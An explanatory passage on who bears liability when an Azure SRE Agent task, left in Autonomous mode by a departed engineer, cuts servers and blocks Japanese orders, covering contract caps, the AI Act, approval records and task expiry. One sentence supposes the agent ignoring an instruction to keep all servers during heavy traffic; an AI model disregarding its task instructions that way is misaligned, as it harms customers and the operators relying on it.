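Cloud contracts commonly limit what a vendor owes, often to the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. Under such a limit, a shop that paid $2,000 a month could recover at most $24,000, even if a bad change cost it $300,000 in orders. The limit usually applies only between the two companies. The shop's own customers didn't agree to it and would normally complain to the shop.

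### A scheduled task whose author has left

Suppose the online shop is in Paris and uses Azure SRE Agent. On 1 March, an engineer creates a task that runs at 02:00 every night and reduces a group of ten servers to two, because few customers are awake. A separate timer restores all ten at 07:00. The engineer is an Administrator, leaves the task in Autonomous mode and sets no end date. The task saves money for months.

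The engineer leaves the company in June. On 1 October, the shop opens in Japan. At 02:00 Paris time, which is 09:00 in Japan, the agent removes eight servers as usual, and Japanese customers can't place orders. The engineer on call takes two hours to find the cause, because nobody left on the team remembers the task.

The AI Act's high-risk rules wouldn't apply here even after December 2027, because the task exists to save money and the shop isn't a critical entity. Responsibility would depend on general law, the contract with Microsoft and what each person could have done.

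The instruction was sensible for a shop that sold only in Europe. Its author was careless not to set an end date, but after June could neither change the task nor see its effects. In many legal systems, an employer is also liable to outsiders for mistakes its staff make in the course of their work, so a customer would have little reason to pursue the author.

Nobody approved the change that night, and the closest thing to an approval was the author's choice of Autonomous mode seven months earlier. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that attackers can exploit a stale "allow" decision, meaning permission that a system checked once and never rechecked. Here the old permission caused harm without an attacker. In Review mode, an Administrator would have had to approve the reduction. The Administrator's share of the blame would then depend largely on whether the request showed the new traffic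 from Japan.

The owner of the ordering system bears more responsibility. Whoever prepared the launch should have checked which automatic jobs changed the servers at night. But if the shop hadn't told anyone to look after the departed engineer's tasks, the responsibility lies with the managers who let an agent change production with no one in charge of it.

The employer would probably bear most of the responsibility, whichever employee was at fault. It chose to use the agent, gave it permission to resize production servers and let the author leave without a handover. Customers also placed their orders with the employer, so they would hold it responsible.

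Microsoft's share of the responsibility would be small if the agent did what the task said. It would be larger if the task had told the agent to keep all ten servers during heavy traffic and the agent ignored that instruction. Microsoft also said in August that every change needs human approval, which conflicts with the documented default, and the shop might have relied on that statement. The shop's own mistakes wouldn't rule out a fault in the product, just as "user error" didn't settle Amazon's dispute over Kiro. Even so, the liability terms might limit what the shop could recover.

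The result would be different for a designated electricity company whose agent was high-risk and had to comply with the Act. Article 26 would require the company to assign oversight to competent people. If the only overseer left in June and nobody took over, the company would be in breach even if the agent had done no harm.

#### The records that would settle it

| Question | Record that would answer it |
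|---|---|
| What did the task say on 1 October, and who had edited it? | Every version of its text and settings, with the account and time |
| Who was responsible for it after June? | A list of task owners with handover dates |
| Who let the agent resize these servers? | The log of permission changes |
| What did the agent read and do that night? | Logs from Azure and the monitoring system, as well as the agent's summary |
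| Who knew that night-time traffic would grow? | The launch plan and its approvals |
| What had Microsoft promised? | Saved copies of the terms and documentation in force that night |

Microsoft's list of tasks has a "Created by" column, so the shop could identify who wrote the task, but the column doesn't show who edited it later. Microsoft keeps a task's run history when somebody edits it, but its documentation doesn't mention keeping the earlier instructions. A company that may need to prove who wrote a particular sentence should store each version itself, where the agent can't alter it.

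Keeping logs for six months would not be enough in this case, because the shop would delete the evidence from 1 March at the start of September, a month before the outage. Records of who created, edited and authorised a task should last for as long as the task runs, plus the time allowed for bringing a legal claim.

An expiry date might have prevented the outage. Microsoft lets customers set an end date or a maximum number of runs. With a limit of 90 runs, the author would have had to renew the task at the end of May, and it would have stopped again in late August unless a current employee took it over. Expiry can also cause problems, since a disk may fill up if a clean-up task stops. The shop should send a reminder a week before each task expires, to a team address that will still work if an employee leaves.
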